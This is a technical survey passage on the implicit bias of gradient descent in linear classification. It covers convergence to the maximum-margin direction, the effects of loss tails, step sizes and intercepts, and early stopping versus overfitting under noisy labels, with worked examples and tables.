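$$\sum_i \ell(z_i)\Big|_{w = ru} \leq\; n\,\ell(r m_u) \;<\; \ell(r m_v) \;\leq\; \sum_i \ell(z_i)\Big|_{w = rv}.$$

The middle inequality holds once $r$ is large enough that $\ell(rm_v)/\ell(rm_u)$ exceeds $n$, and the condition on the loss guarantees that such an $r$ exists. Both vectors have the same length and therefore the same penalty, so the one along $v$ has the higher penalised loss. Rosset and colleagues apply the same comparison to all directions close to $v$ at once, which rules out $v$ as a limit.

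For the hinge loss, the smallest score tends to 1 as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Among weights that achieve this, the penalty favours the shortest, which is by definition the maximum-margin solution. The condition is sufficient, and Rosset and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that it is also necessary for convex losses that fall to zero.

The inequality also indicates how weak the penalty has to be. For $e^{-z}$ it requires $r > \ln n/(m_u - m_v)$. This bound grows only logarithmically with the number of examples, but distinguishing two directions with nearly equal margins requires a very large weight norm.

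The theorem covers every $p \geq 1$, and the case $p = 1$ describes boosting, a method that builds a classifier as a weighted sum of many simple rules. AdaBoost, the original version, amounts to coordinate descent on the exponential loss, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope at each step. With small enough steps it converges to the maximum $\ell_1$ margin, a result that Soudry and colleagues credit to Zhang and Yu and to Telgarsky. The single example $x = (2,1)$ shows why the norm differs from that of gradient descent. The slope is always twice as steep in the first weight as in the second, so coordinate descent changes only the first weight and moves along $(1,0)$, the $\ell_1$ solution, while gradient descent changes both and moves along $(2,1)$, the $\ell_2$ solution.

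### Why gradient descent finds the same direction

The theorem about penalties concerns minimisers, so it doesn't tell us what an unpenalised run will do. Soudry and colleagues answered that question for gradient descent. Let $\hat w$ be the smallest-norm vector that gives every example a signed score of at least 1. For any separable dataset, any smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, any starting point and any small enough fixed step size, they proved that

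$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows no faster than $\log\log t$. For almost every dataset it stays bounded. Dividing by the length gives convergence to the maximum-margin direction.

The main idea is easiest to follow with the loss $e^{-z}$ and with each label absorbed into its input, so that every label is $+1$. Suppose the direction of the weights converges to some $u$, and write $w = g u + \rho$, where $g$ tends to infinity and $\rho$ grows more slowly. The negative gradient is then

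$$-\nabla L(w) = \sum_i e^{-g\, u\cdot x_i}\, e^{-\rho\cdot x_i}\, x_i.$$

Each example's influence falls exponentially in $g$, at a rate set by its score under $u$. If two examples have scores of 0.5 and 0.6, then at $g = 100$ the first factor is 22,000 times larger for the first example. Eventually only the examples with the smallest score, the support vectors, matter.

From then on the weights grow by adding positive multiples of support vectors. Since their length tends to infinity, whatever they contained earlier becomes negligible, and $u$ itself must be a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Rescale it so that its smallest score is 1, and call the coefficients $\alpha_i$. Then

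$$\hat w = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \geq 0, \qquad \alpha_i = 0 \text{ whenever } \hat w \cdot x_i > 1.$$

These are the first-order (KKT) conditions for the smallest-norm problem. The problem is convex, so any vector that satisfies them is its solution. This sketch assumes that the direction converges, and most of the full proof goes into proving that it does.

With an exponential tail, $w$ must grow like $\log t$ for its rate of change to match the gradient. If $w = \hat w \log t$, the support vectors have score $\log t$, so each enters the gradient with weight $e^{-\log t} = 1/t$. The derivative of $\hat w \log t$ is $\hat w/t$, which shrinks at the same rate.

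The starting point does not affect the limit because the weights eventually grow much larger than it. Any component of the starting weights perpendicular to all the inputs keeps its original size throughout, but components within the span of the data can vanish even in absolute terms. When the support vectors span the data, Soudry and colleagues show for almost every dataset that the remainder $\rho(t)$ converges to a vector $\tilde w$ satisfying $\eta\, e^{-\tilde w \cdot x_i} = \alpha_i$ for each support vector, and these equations do not involve the starting weights.

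### How slowly the direction settles

For almost every dataset, the distance between $w(t)/\|w(t)\|$ and the maximum-margin direction and the shortfall in the margin both shrink like $1/\log t$. The training loss falls like $1/t$. Soudry and colleagues give an example showing that these rates are tight, up to a possible $\log\log t$ factor in some cases. Halving the error in direction therefore requires roughly squaring the training time, and the loss must become exponentially small before the direction is accurate.

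A dataset with 1,000 copies of $(1,0)$ and one copy of $(0,1)$, all labelled $+1$, makes this concrete. Any weights with two positive entries classify it perfectly. The normalised margin is $\min(w_1,w_2)/\|w\|$, which is largest along $(1,1)$, where it equals 0.707. The copies make no difference to this optimum. With the exponential loss summed over the examples,

$$L(w) = 1000\,e^{-w_1} + e^{-w_2},$$

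the two weights evolve separately. Gradient flow from zero gives

$$w(t) = \big(\ln(1 + 1000t),\ \ln(1+t)\big).$$

With a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, the minimiser solves $w_1 e^{w_1} = 1000/\lambda$ and $w_2 e^{w_2} = 1/\lambda$. Matching the two procedures by the usual rule $\lambda = 1/t$ gives:

| $t = 1/\lambda$ | Flow | Its margin | Its training loss | Penalised solution | Its margin |
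|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $(6.9,\ 0.7)$ | 0.10 | 1.5 | $(5.2,\ 0.6)$ | 0.11 |
| $10^3$ | $(13.8,\ 6.9)$ | 0.447 | $2\times10^{-3}$ | $(11.4,\ 5.2)$ | 0.419 |
| $10^6$ | $(20.7,\ 13.8)$ | 0.555 | $2\times10^{-6}$ | $(17.8,\ 11.4)$ | 0.538 |
| $10^{12}$ | $(34.5,\ 27.6)$ | 0.625 | $2\times10^{-12}$ | $(31.1,\ 24.4)$ | 0.618 |

At first the flow moves almost entirely along the first axis, because 1,000 examples pull that way and one pulls the other way. The common examples soon reach high scores and their pull fades. By $t = 1000$ the two groups pull almost equally hard, and from then on the weights move along $(1,1)$. For large $t$,

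$$w(t) \approx (1,1)\ln t + (\ln 1000,\ 0),$$

which is the formula of Soudry and colleagues with $\hat w = (1,1)$. The head start of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ in the first weight never goes away. It only becomes small compared with $\ln t$. To get within 1% of the best margin, the flow needs until about $t = 10^{149}$, long after ordinary floating-point arithmetic would have rounded every update to nothing.

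The margin of the penalised solution grows no faster, and passes 0.6 only when $\lambda$ has fallen to about $10^{-10}$. In the table it is smaller than the flow's margin from $t = 10^3$ onwards, because the rule $\lambda = 1/t$ gives the penalised solution shorter weights. At equal length, the penalised solution has the larger margin. For $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ it has length 21.2 and margin 0.538, while the flow's margin at that length is 0.525. The penalised solution has the lowest loss of any weights of its length, and on this dataset lower loss comes with a slightly larger margin.

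Repeating an example 1,000 times is the same as giving it 1,000 times the weight in the loss. Such weights therefore affect any realistic run of logistic regression but not its limit. This also matters when training deep networks on weighted examples.

The slow growth of the weights can raise the validation loss even while the classifier improves. If the maximum-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the score of that example tends to minus infinity, and Soudry and colleagues show that the validation loss must then grow at least like $\log t$. They trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 images using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Between epochs 200 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 11.1% to 8.9%. They conclude that one should use the validation error rather than the loss to decide when to stop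 training. A fixed penalty on the weights prevents this growth in the validation loss.

A larger margin does not guarantee better predictions, though. Rosset and colleagues mention experiments by Breiman and by Grove and Schuurmans in which maximising the margin seemed to make predictions worse, and they expect that keeping some penalty would often be better.

Gradient descent approaches the limit slowly partly because the step size is fixed while the gradient vanishes as the fit improves. Other choices of step size are faster. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2019), Nacson, Lee and colleagues divide each step by the size of the gradient and prove that, for the exponential loss, the shortfall in the margin then falls like $\log t/\sqrt t$. On the 1,000-to-1 data, the flow has to travel a distance of about 490 to get within 1% of the best margin, which would take about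 5,000 normalised steps of length 0.1. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) increases the step size on a schedule fixed in advance and proves that the logistic loss then falls exponentially in the number of steps without oscillating.

### Losses with heavier tails

Now replace the exponential loss by $1/z$ on the same data. The objective is $1000/w_1 + 1/w_2$, and training has to start from positive weights because the loss is infinite at zero. Gradient flow gives

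$$w_1^3 = w_1(0)^3 + 3000t, \qquad w_2^3 = w_2(0)^3 + 3t,$$

so the ratio $w_1/w_2$ tends to $\sqrt[3]{1000} = 10$. The penalised solution satisfies $w_1^3 = 1000/\lambda$ and $w_2^3 = 1/\lambda$, so its ratio is exactly 10 for every $\lambda$. Both procedures tend to the direction $(10,1)$, whose margin is 0.0995, about a seventh of the best. The common examples keep their influence forever. This time the two procedures agree quickly, and on a poor classifier.

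Ji and colleagues proved that the agreement holds for any convex loss that decreases strictly to zero and any separable data, provided the step size is small enough. If either the gradient-descent path or the regularisation path converges to a direction, the other converges to the same direction. The tail of the loss determines whether there is such a direction and, if so, which one it is.

One half of the proof is geometric. Let $\bar w(B)$ be the lowest-risk vector of length at most $B$. A gradient-descent step never increases the distance to a vector whose risk is at least as low as that of the new weights, so the weights never move away from $\bar w(B)$ while they stay inside the ball of radius $B$. Suppose the weights converge to a direction $u$, but $\bar w(B)$ keeps pointing in a different direction for arbitrarily large $B$. Moving out along $u$, the weights pass close to the point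 on that ray nearest to $\bar w(B)$. They then continue outwards, and their distance to $\bar w(B)$ grows while they are still inside the ball, a contradiction.

For the other half, suppose the regularisation path converges to $u$. Ji and colleagues show that, for any chosen small percentage, once the weights $w$ are long enough, their risk is at least that of the vector along $u$ that is longer than $w$ by that percentage. By convexity, the gradient step then points towards that vector. Nearly all further growth in the length of $w$ therefore comes from growth along $u$, so the direction of $w$ also converges to $u$.

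The result extends to data that are only partly separable. One component of the weights then converges to the same finite point under both procedures. The perpendicular component diverges to infinity, and the statement about directions still holds for it.

For a loss with tail $z^{-b}$, Ji and colleagues prove that the common limiting direction exists and has a margin at least of order $n^{-1/(b+1)}$. They also construct data that attain this order although the best possible margin stays constant as $n$ grows. The 1,000-to-1 data give a larger margin, of order $n^{-1/(b+2)}$, because the two kinds of example are perpendicular and learning one does not harm the other. Moving the lone example from $(0,1)$ to $(-0.6, 0.8)$ puts them in partial conflict. Under the loss $1/z$, the limiting direction is then exactly $(5,4)$. Its margin is 0.031, close to $1/\sqrt{1001}$, while the best possible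 margin is 0.447.

A loss can be smooth, convex and strictly decreasing and still have no limiting direction. Ji and colleagues construct one that alternates infinitely often between stretches resembling $e^{-z}$ and stretches resembling $1/z$, and place the switches so that the penalised direction never stops oscillating.

Nacson and colleagues showed that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction if the slope of the loss eventually falls faster than every power of $1/z$ and the loss meets some technical conditions that exclude oscillation. Their theorem also covers linear networks of any depth. It assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. It does not cover polynomial tails, for which they show that the limit can be different.

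Within the good class, they asked which tail gives the fastest convergence under a fixed step size. With tails heavier than exponential, the margin shortfall cannot shrink faster than order $1/\log t$, which the exponential tail achieves. For lighter tails, their upper bound on the shortfall is worse, and with slope $-e^{-z^2}$ it is of order $1/\sqrt{\log t}$. They conclude that the exponential tail is optimal, but their case is weaker against lighter tails than against heavier ones, because particular datasets can do better than an upper bound suggests. On the 1,000-to-1 data, gradient flow from zero with slope $-e^{-z^2}$ has a margin of 0.64 at $t = 10^6$, against 0.555 for the exponential loss.

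### The hinge loss, where the two routes part

With the hinge loss, a vanishing penalty leads to the maximum margin, but gradient descent generally does not. The loss is exactly zero once every score reaches 1, so training stops at the first such point. Nacson and colleagues note that this point typically depends on the starting weights.

On the 1,000-to-1 data, a run that starts from $(5,0)$ does not change the first weight, because the common examples already have zero loss. The second weight rises to 1, and the run stops at $(5,1)$ with a margin of 0.196. The penalised solution is $(1,1)$ for every $\lambda \leq 1$. Under the exponential loss, the same starting point has almost no effect by $t = 10^6$, when the flows from $(5,0)$ and from zero agree to six decimal places.

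| Loss | Flow from $(5,0)$ or, for $1/z$, from $(5,1)$ | Vanishing penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Direction $(1,1)$, margin 0.707 | Direction $(1,1)$, margin 0.707 |
| $1/z$ | Direction $(10,1)$, margin 0.0995 | Direction $(10,1)$, margin 0.0995 |
| Hinge | Stops at $(5,1)$, margin 0.196 | Point $(1,1)$, margin 0.707 |

With the hinge loss, the flow from zero reaches the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 only because these examples are perpendicular. If the lone example is $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead, the flow first runs along $(1,0)$ until the common examples reach a score of 1, then follows the lone example and stops at about $(1.24, 0.32)$. The smallest weights that meet the condition are $(1, 0.5)$.

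The theorem of Ji and colleagues does not apply to the hinge loss, which is not strictly decreasing. The hinge loss does satisfy Rosset and colleagues' condition, which requires a loss to penalise the smallest score heavily enough. But implicit regularisation also needs a loss that keeps decreasing after every example is classified correctly by a comfortable margin.

### More than two classes, and the intercept

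With $K$ classes the model has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class. Rosset and colleagues extend their theorem to this case, and Soudry and colleagues prove the counterpart for gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. For almost every separable dataset, both directions solve

$$\min \sum_{k=1}^K \|w_k\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_{y_i}\cdot x_i \geq w_k\cdot x_i + 1 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } k \neq y_i.$$

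The correct class must score at least 1 higher than every other class, and the weights must have the smallest total norm that achieves this. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Multiclass Data* (Ravi, Scott and colleagues, 2024) extended the notion of an exponential tail to multiclass losses other than cross-entropy.

Adding the same vector to every $w_k$ changes no prediction. The penalty forces the $w_k$ to sum to zero, while gradient descent keeps their sum at its initial value because the updates sum to zero across classes. This difference does not affect the limiting direction, since the sum stays fixed as the weights grow.

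The intercept causes a more lasting difference. An explicit penalty can leave out the intercept $b$, but gradient descent on inputs with an appended 1 cannot, so its limit minimises $\|w\|^2 + b^2$. Suppose there is a positive example at $x = 5$ and a negative one at $x = -1$. The standard support vector machine puts the boundary at the midpoint, $x = 2$, with $w = 1/3$ and $b = -2/3$. Minimising $w^2 + b^2$ instead gives $w = 1/2$ and $b = -1/2$, which puts the boundary at $x = 1$, and more training will not move it to the midpoint.

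The learning rate of the intercept controls this effect. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) extends the theory to weights and intercepts with separate learning rates. By a change of variables, appending a constant $c$ instead of 1 is equivalent to training the intercept with $c^2$ times the step size, and the limit then minimises $\|w\|^2 + b^2/c^2$. In the example, making the intercept's learning rate at least twice the weight's is enough to move the boundary to $x = 2$.

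### Large steps

All the gradient descent results so far assume steps small enough that the loss decreases every time. In practice, people often use larger steps, and the loss oscillates before it falls. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, showed that for the logistic loss with any constant step size, the weights still converge to the maximum-margin direction at rate $1/\log t$. They assume that the support vectors span the data and have positive coefficients $\alpha_i$. The constants in their bounds can grow exponentially with the step size.

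The exponential loss has the same tail as the logistic loss, but gradient descent on it can diverge when the steps are large. In one counterexample, there are two positive examples, $(\gamma, 1)$ and $(\gamma, -1)$, with $\gamma$ below $1/4$, and the step size is at least 4. The maximum-margin direction is $(1,0)$. From suitable starting points, a step overshoots in the second weight and makes one of the scores very negative. The loss is very steep there, so the next step overshoots even further in the opposite direction. The second weight changes sign at every step, and the loss tends to infinity. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size, which limits the length of each step. So with large steps, the shape of the loss at negative scores matters as well as its tail.

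Large steps can also reduce the loss much faster. In *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (2024), Wu, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the oscillation lasts at most on the order of $\eta$ steps, after which the loss falls steadily at a rate of about $1/(\eta t)$. If $\eta$ is proportional to the total number of steps $T$, the final loss is of order $1/T^2$, up to logarithms. They also give a dataset on which the final loss is at least of order $1/T$ whenever the loss decreases at every step.

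Three papers from October 2026 improve the bound on the oscillating phase. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) shows that, once the step size is large enough, the number of steps in this phase is at most a power of $\log\eta$. Setting $\eta = 1/\epsilon$ therefore brings the loss down to $\epsilon$ in a number of steps that grows only like a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (Wen, Wen and Teng, 2026) shows that the worst-case length of the phase is exactly of order $(\log\eta)^{\min(n-2,\,d-2)}$ for a fixed number of examples and a small enough fixed margin. This refutes a conjecture by Crawshaw and Liu, who had proved a bound independent of the step size in two dimensions and conjectured that one exists in every dimension.

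Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*, prove that for a fixed dataset with inputs of length at most 1 and margin $\gamma$, gradient descent can reach any target loss in at most $4n/\gamma^2 + 1$ steps, with any number of classes, if the step size is large enough. This does not contradict the result of Wen and colleagues, because the step size needed depends on the dataset, and Wen and colleagues choose a new worst dataset for each step size.

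The proof by Musat and Boumal relies on a limit that Tyurin (2024) had identified for two classes in *From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm*. The weights are divided by the step size, and the step size goes to infinity. In this limit, misclassified examples contribute to each update with full weight and correctly classified ones contribute nothing, so gradient descent becomes a batch version of the perceptron, a learning rule from 1958. The perceptron stops as soon as it has separated the data, and Ji and colleagues note that one can't place a reasonable lower bound on the margin it achieves.

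A tiny loss reached by large steps is therefore weak evidence of a large margin. On the 1,000-to-1 data with the summed logistic loss, one step from zero with $\eta = 100$ gives the weights $(50{,}000,\ 50)$, with a training loss of $2\times10^{-22}$ and a margin of 0.001. Gradient flow on the exponential loss had a margin of 0.555 when its loss was still $2\times10^{-6}$. The large-step run still converges to the direction $(1,1)$, but the second weight would need roughly $e^{25{,}000}$ more steps to reach half the size of the first. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues could not prove a good margin when the step size grows with the budget, because their bound on the length of the weights grows in proportion to the step size.

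## Noisy labels in high dimension: stopping early, penalising, or training to the end

With separable data and the logistic loss, the direction of the classifier approaches the maximum-margin direction both as the penalty shrinks to zero and as gradient descent runs indefinitely. If some labels are wrong, the maximum-margin direction fits those too, so stopping early or keeping a positive penalty may give better predictions. In *Benefits of Early Stopping*, Wu and colleagues work out when this happens for problems with more dimensions than examples.

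### A separable sample from a noisy population

The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The labels follow a logistic model, in which an input $x$ is labelled positive with probability $p_{w^*}(x)$, where $p_w(x) = 1/(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$ and $w^*$ are the true weights.

The true score $w^*\cdot x$ has bounded variance, so even $w^*$ misclassifies a constant fraction of new examples. The rank of $\Sigma$ is at least $n$, so the training sample is separable even though the population is not.

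Let $R(w)$ be the expected logistic loss on a new example and $E(w)$ the error rate. Both are smallest at $w^*$, and the excess risk or excess error of $w$ is the amount by which it exceeds that minimum. Wu and colleagues define the calibration error as

$$C(w) = \mathbb{E}\,\big(p_w(x) - p_{w^*}(x)\big)^2.$$

Calibration usually means something weaker, namely that 80% of the inputs with a predicted probability of 0.8 are positive. Zero weights pass that test here, because they give every input a probability of 0.5 and half of all labels are positive, but their $C$ is still positive.

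The three measures form a chain:

$$E(w) - E(w^*) \;\leq\; 2\sqrt{C(w)} \;\leq\; \sqrt{2\,\big(R(w) - R(w^*)\big)}.$$

For the first inequality, if $w$ and $w^*$ disagree about the label of $x$, the error rate at $x$ rises by $|2p_{w^*}(x) - 1|$. This is at most $2|p_w(x) - p_{w^*}(x)|$, because $p_w(x)$ and $p_{w^*}(x)$ lie on opposite sides of one half. The second inequality holds because the excess logistic risk is the average relative entropy between the true and predicted probabilities, which is at least twice their squared difference. A low excess logistic risk therefore guarantees accurate probabilities and a low excess error rate, but a low excess error rate does not guarantee either of the other two.

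Wu and colleagues simulated 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions. The $i$-th input coordinate had variance $i^{-2}$, and the first 100 true weights were 1 and the rest 0. The true score then has variance 1.63, so even $w^*$ misclassifies about 29% of new examples. The excess risk and excess error were both small at a suitable stopping time and grew as gradient descent approached a perfect fit.

### What stopping achieves

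The proof that stopping works uses the inequality from the least-squares case. With training started from zero and any reference vector $u$, it reads

$$\frac{\|w_t - u\|^2}{2\eta t} + L(w_t) \;\leq\; L(u) + \frac{\|u\|^2}{2\eta t}.$$

Gradient descent stops here at the first step where the training risk falls to $L(u)$. One step earlier the risk was at least $L(u)$, so the inequality gives $\|w_{t-1} - u\| \leq \|u\|$. The last step adds at most 1, so the stopped weights are no longer than about $2\|u\|$. For weights up to this length, training risk and population risk differ by at most the order of $\|u\|\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/n}$, up to logarithms, so the stopped weights predict almost as well as $u$. The bound depends on the total variance of the inputs and not on the number of dimensions.

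Wu and colleagues set $u$ to the part of $w^*$ in its $k$ most important directions, with $k$ growing slowly with $n$. They conclude that the excess logistic risk tends to zero for every problem of this kind with finite total input variance, even if $w^*$ has infinite length. By the chain above, the calibration error and the excess error also vanish. The stopping time depends on $L(u)$, and hence on the true weights, so the theorem applies to a perfectly tuned run and doesn't provide a usable stopping rule. Wu and colleagues note that the same proof works for the penalised solution with a suitable $\lambda$.

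### What training to the end costs

At the other extreme, consider an input whose true probability of a positive label is 0.7. As the weights grow in a fixed direction, the predicted probability at that input tends to 1 or 0, so its squared error relative to the true probability tends to at least 0.09. At least 30% of the labels at that input disagree with the classifier, so the logistic loss grows without bound, as the validation loss does after a single mistake. Wu and colleagues prove that the population logistic risk diverges and the calibration error stays above a positive constant.

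The theorem covers any weights whose direction converges while their norm diverges, so it applies both to gradient descent run indefinitely and to the penalised solution as $\lambda \to 0$. Both methods fail in these limits but do well with a suitable stopping time or penalty strength.

Overparameterisation is not the only cause of overconfidence. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) shows that unpenalised logistic regression is overconfident even when the logistic model is correct. Its calibration error is of order $d/n$ when $d$ and $n$ grow together.

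The error rate doesn't depend on the length of the weights, so a bad limit in the error rate has to come from their direction. Wu and colleagues give a lower bound on the excess error of every interpolating classifier, that is, every classifier that gets all the training labels right. They assume that the true score depends on only $k$ directions and that the rank $d$ of $\Sigma$ is of order $n\ln n$. Because the labels are noisy, any weights confined to the $k$ signal directions get a constant fraction of the training examples clearly wrong. An interpolating classifier has to correct those examples using the other directions. With every direction rescaled to unit variance, the other directions then make up a share of order $n/d$ of the squared length of the weights. The excess error is at least proportional to that share, so it is at least of order $1/\ln n$.

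Going from a thousand examples to a million only halves $1/\ln n$, and reaching an excess error of $\epsilon$ takes at least $e^{c/\epsilon}$ examples for some constant $c$. Stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many in some cases, such as when $w^*$ has finite length. The February 2025 version of the paper states the stronger bound $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$, but the last step of its proof replaces $1 - 1/\sqrt{1+x}$ by a multiple of $\sqrt{x}$. For small $x$, $1 - 1/\sqrt{1+x}$ is close to $x/2$, so the argument supports $1/\ln n$ instead, though the number of examples is exponential in $1/\epsilon$ under either bound.

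*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) proves the $n/d$ bound without assuming that the signal lies in a few directions. The inputs come from two overlapping Gaussian clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and each label is flipped with probability $q < 1/2$. The best classifier is still linear, with weights $w^* = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$, but the label probabilities no longer follow a logistic model.

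Training stops at the first step where $\|w_t\| \geq 4\|w^*\|$, which requires knowing only the length of the true weights. The excess error is of order $n^{-2a/(2a+1)}$ if the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ fall like $i^{-2a}$ with $a > 1/2$, and of order $(\log n)/n$ if they fall exponentially. No method can guarantee a better rate in $n$ over all mean vectors of bounded size.

An important part of Buna and colleagues' proof is a better conversion from logistic risk to error rate. For eigenvalues $i^{-2}$ and true weights of finite length, Wu and colleagues bound the excess logistic risk by about $n^{-2/3}$, but converting this to a bound on the excess error takes a square root, which gives $n^{-1/3}$. Buna and colleagues show that in their model, once the excess logistic risk is small, the excess error is at most proportional to it, and they obtain $n^{-2/3}$ for the excess error. They also simulated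 972 examples in 3,888 dimensions with 10% of the labels flipped. Under both kinds of spectrum, the excess error fell at first and then rose as training approached a perfect fit.

### How far apart the two paths can be

Since stopping and penalising have similar guarantees, one may ask how similar the solutions are. The inequality above answers this in a few lines. Let $w$ be the weights after $t$ steps from zero, and let $u$ now be the minimiser of $L(u) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|u\|^2$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. At the minimum, $-\nabla L(u) = \lambda u$. Multiplying the inequality by $\eta t$ and then using convexity gives

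$$\tfrac12\|w-u\|^2 - \tfrac12\|u\|^2 \;\leq\; \eta t\,\big(L(u) - L(w)\big) \;\leq\; \eta t\,\nabla L(u)\cdot(u - w) \;=\; -u\cdot(u-w).$$

Expanding the squares and collecting terms leaves

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + \|u\|^2 \;\leq\; 2\,u\cdot w.$$

Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two solutions and $r = \|w\|/\|u\|$ the ratio of their lengths. Dividing by $\|u\|^2$ turns the inequality into

$$\tfrac12 r^2 + 1 \;\leq\; 2r\cos\theta.$$

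The left side is at least $\sqrt2\,r$, because the mean of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product. So $\cos\theta \geq 1/\sqrt2$, and the angle is at most 45 degrees. Since $\cos\theta \leq 1$, we also have $\frac12r^2 - 2r + 1 \leq 0$, so $r$ lies between $2-\sqrt2$ and $2+\sqrt2$. Wu and colleagues round these limits outwards to 0.585 and 3.415.

The worst angle and the worst ratio cannot occur together, because an angle of 45 degrees requires $r = \sqrt2$ and the extreme ratios require the two solutions to be parallel. The bound holds for every smooth convex risk and every stopping time, so it is loose for particular problems. In least squares, the ratio always lies between 1 and 1.30. On the 1,000-to-1 data from the logistic case, the two solutions at $t = 1000$ are 2 degrees apart and their lengths differ by a factor of 1.23.

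For logistic regression on separable data, the angle between the two solutions tends to zero, but the distance between them need not, because both lengths diverge. Wu and colleagues prove that the distance does tend to zero for a suitable choice of $\lambda$ at each $t$, provided the support vectors with positive coefficients span the data. In that case, the part of the weights perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction converges to the same finite vector under both procedures, and $\lambda$ can be chosen to make the parts along that direction agree.

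The rule $\lambda = 1/t$ does not do this. On the 1,000-to-1 data with the exponential loss, the distances from gradient flow at time $t$ to the penalised solution are:

| $t$ | With $\lambda = 1/t$ | With $\lambda$ matching the part along $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 2.9 | 0.44 |
| $10^6$ | 3.8 | 0.27 |
| $10^{12}$ | 4.7 | 0.15 |

If the support vectors do not span the data, there may be no $\lambda$ that brings the penalised solution close to the gradient-flow solution. Wu and colleagues give a counterexample with two positive examples, $(\gamma, 0)$ and $(\gamma, \gamma_2)$, where $0 < \gamma_2 < \gamma < 1$. The maximum-margin direction is $(1,0)$, a multiple of the first example alone. The gradient from the second example keeps increasing the second weight, so that weight also diverges, but only like the logarithm of the first. When the first weights are equal, the second weight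 is larger under gradient flow than under the penalty by about $\frac{1}{\gamma_2}\ln\ln\|w\|$. Weakening the penalty enough to close this gap would make the first weight far too large.

The divergence is extremely slow. For $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.5$ with the exponential loss, the distance is about 2.4 when the weights have length 320 and about 4.9 when they have length 3.2 million. The training loss is already below $10^{-110}$ at length 320. The example rules out a general theorem but does not affect training on a computer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the distance always tends either to zero or to infinity, depending on the geometry of the data.

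### When fitting the noise does little harm

Other papers prove that benign overfitting also occurs in classification, with the maximum-margin classifier nearly optimal despite fitting every noisy label. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, study two classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and flip each label with probability $q$. When the noise around the means has unit variance in every direction and $d$ is large enough compared with $n$, they bound the test error by

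$$q + \frac{c}{(1-2q)^2}\left(\frac{qn}{d} + \frac{1}{\|\mu\|^2} + \frac{d}{n\|\mu\|^4}\right).$$

The term $qn/d$ comes from fitting the flipped labels. The term $1/\|\mu\|^2$ reflects the overlap of the two classes, and the last term reflects the difficulty of estimating $\mu$ from $n$ examples. For Gaussian noise and $d$ growing faster than $n^2$, the error provably tends to $q$, the best possible value, exactly when $\|\mu\|$ grows faster than $(d/n)^{1/4}$.

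In so many dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. Each example therefore has its own noise direction, and because the noise vector has length about $\sqrt d$, a small weight along that direction is enough to fit a flipped label. A new input has almost no component in that direction, so the correction hardly affects its score. Every example becomes a support vector, and under most of the conditions studied by Hashimoto and colleagues, the maximum-margin solution equals the smallest-norm least-squares fit to the labels. They found that the noise vectors need not have the equal lengths or light tails that earlier proofs had assumed.

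These results do not contradict the lower bounds, because in both the share of the weights that fits noise is of order $n/d$. At a million examples, this ratio is 0.07 if $d = n\ln n$ and one in a million if $d = n^2$. The strength of the signal also differs. Wu et al. and Buna et al. keep it constant, so many new inputs lie near the boundary and a slight tilt of the weights changes their predicted labels. In the benign regime, $\|\mu\|$ tends to infinity, so the two classes move apart and hardly any inputs remain near the boundary.

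The shape of the spectrum also matters. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (Cao, Gu and Belkin, 2021) requires the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ to add up to at least a constant times $n^{3/2}$ times the largest one, so the spectrum needs a long tail of directions with similar variance. In the simulation by Wu and colleagues, the eigenvalues add up to only 1.6 times the largest, while $n^{3/2}$ is about 32,000. For spectra that fall this quickly, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the maximum-margin classifier's excess error never vanishes, which would be worse than their general bound for interpolating classifiers.

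Cao and colleagues flip no labels and count the overlap between the classes as the noise. For unit variances they prove that the error is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{c\,n\|\mu\|^4}{n\|\mu\|^2 + d}\right),$$

with matching lower bounds in the main regimes. This is a milder kind of noise, because it disappears as $\|\mu\|$ grows. Hashimoto and colleagues show that flipped labels behave differently. Once the signal is strong, the term $qn/d$ dominates their bound, and a still stronger signal does not reduce it. They prove lower bounds with the same behaviour, so it is not an artefact of the method.

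Adding an intercept makes the conditions for benign overfitting stricter, because the constant feature makes the inputs less perpendicular to one another. To compensate, *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) requires a larger total variance relative to $n$, especially when labels are noisy. However, the threshold does not change if the noise has equal variance in every direction.

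Benign overfitting concerns only the labels a classifier predicts. If 10% of labels are flipped and the classes are far apart, the more likely label has probability 0.9 for almost every input, but the classifier's predicted probability approaches 1 as gradient descent continues. Its logistic loss can therefore grow without bound even when its error rate is the best possible.

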